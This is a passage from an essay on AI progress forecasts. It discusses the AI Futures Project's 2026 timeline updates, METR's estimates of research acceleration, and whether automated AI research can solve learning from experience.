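The AI Futures Project, to which Kokotajlo belongs, now expects much faster progress than any of the 2025 forecasts did. Until August 2026 its forecasts relied mainly on time horizons, which the evaluation group METR calculates from how long people need for the tasks a model can complete. These differ from Cotra's effective horizons. They also partly reflect learning during a task, since the AI Futures Project describes research in which people given more time on a hard task kept improving, while models levelled off. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026)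 called the method weak because nobody knows what time horizon would mean that AI can replace programmers, and they preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI accounts for a 1.7-fold acceleration. In August, even their fastest forecast had given an acceleration that large less than a 4 per cent chance by November. All of them now think AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Their simpler methods, which extrapolate research judgement, automation levels and staff speed-up, give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

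None of the methods in their summary measures how quickly a system learns from experience. On the prior-data model, this omission is reasonable because learning improves along with everything else they extrapolate. On the new-idea model, the trends could continue for skills that developers can train without AI matching a researcher, who has to learn from a few ambiguous results.

The disagreement already shows in estimates of what current systems can do. Among the versions of Lifland and colleagues' model that match the 1.7-fold acceleration, the typical one implies that by September 2026 AI had the research judgement of a median researcher at an AI company. Human experts had recently given an agent 1 and 2 points out of 6 for two research projects. Both assessments could be right if companies' internal models are much better than Claude Opus 4.8, or if judgement about AI experiments with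 a clear measure of success does not carry over to choosing and abandoning hypotheses.

The experiment by Owen and Bye bears most directly on Kokotajlo's argument that automated research will soon solve learning on the job. Their agents could spend thousands of dollars of computing time but failed to match Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, which trains a model on its own earlier mistakes. This technique is a small example of the kind of idea that Kokotajlo expects AI researchers to find. The test covers only one technique, but researchers can repeat it with every new model to see whether the 15 per cent rises.
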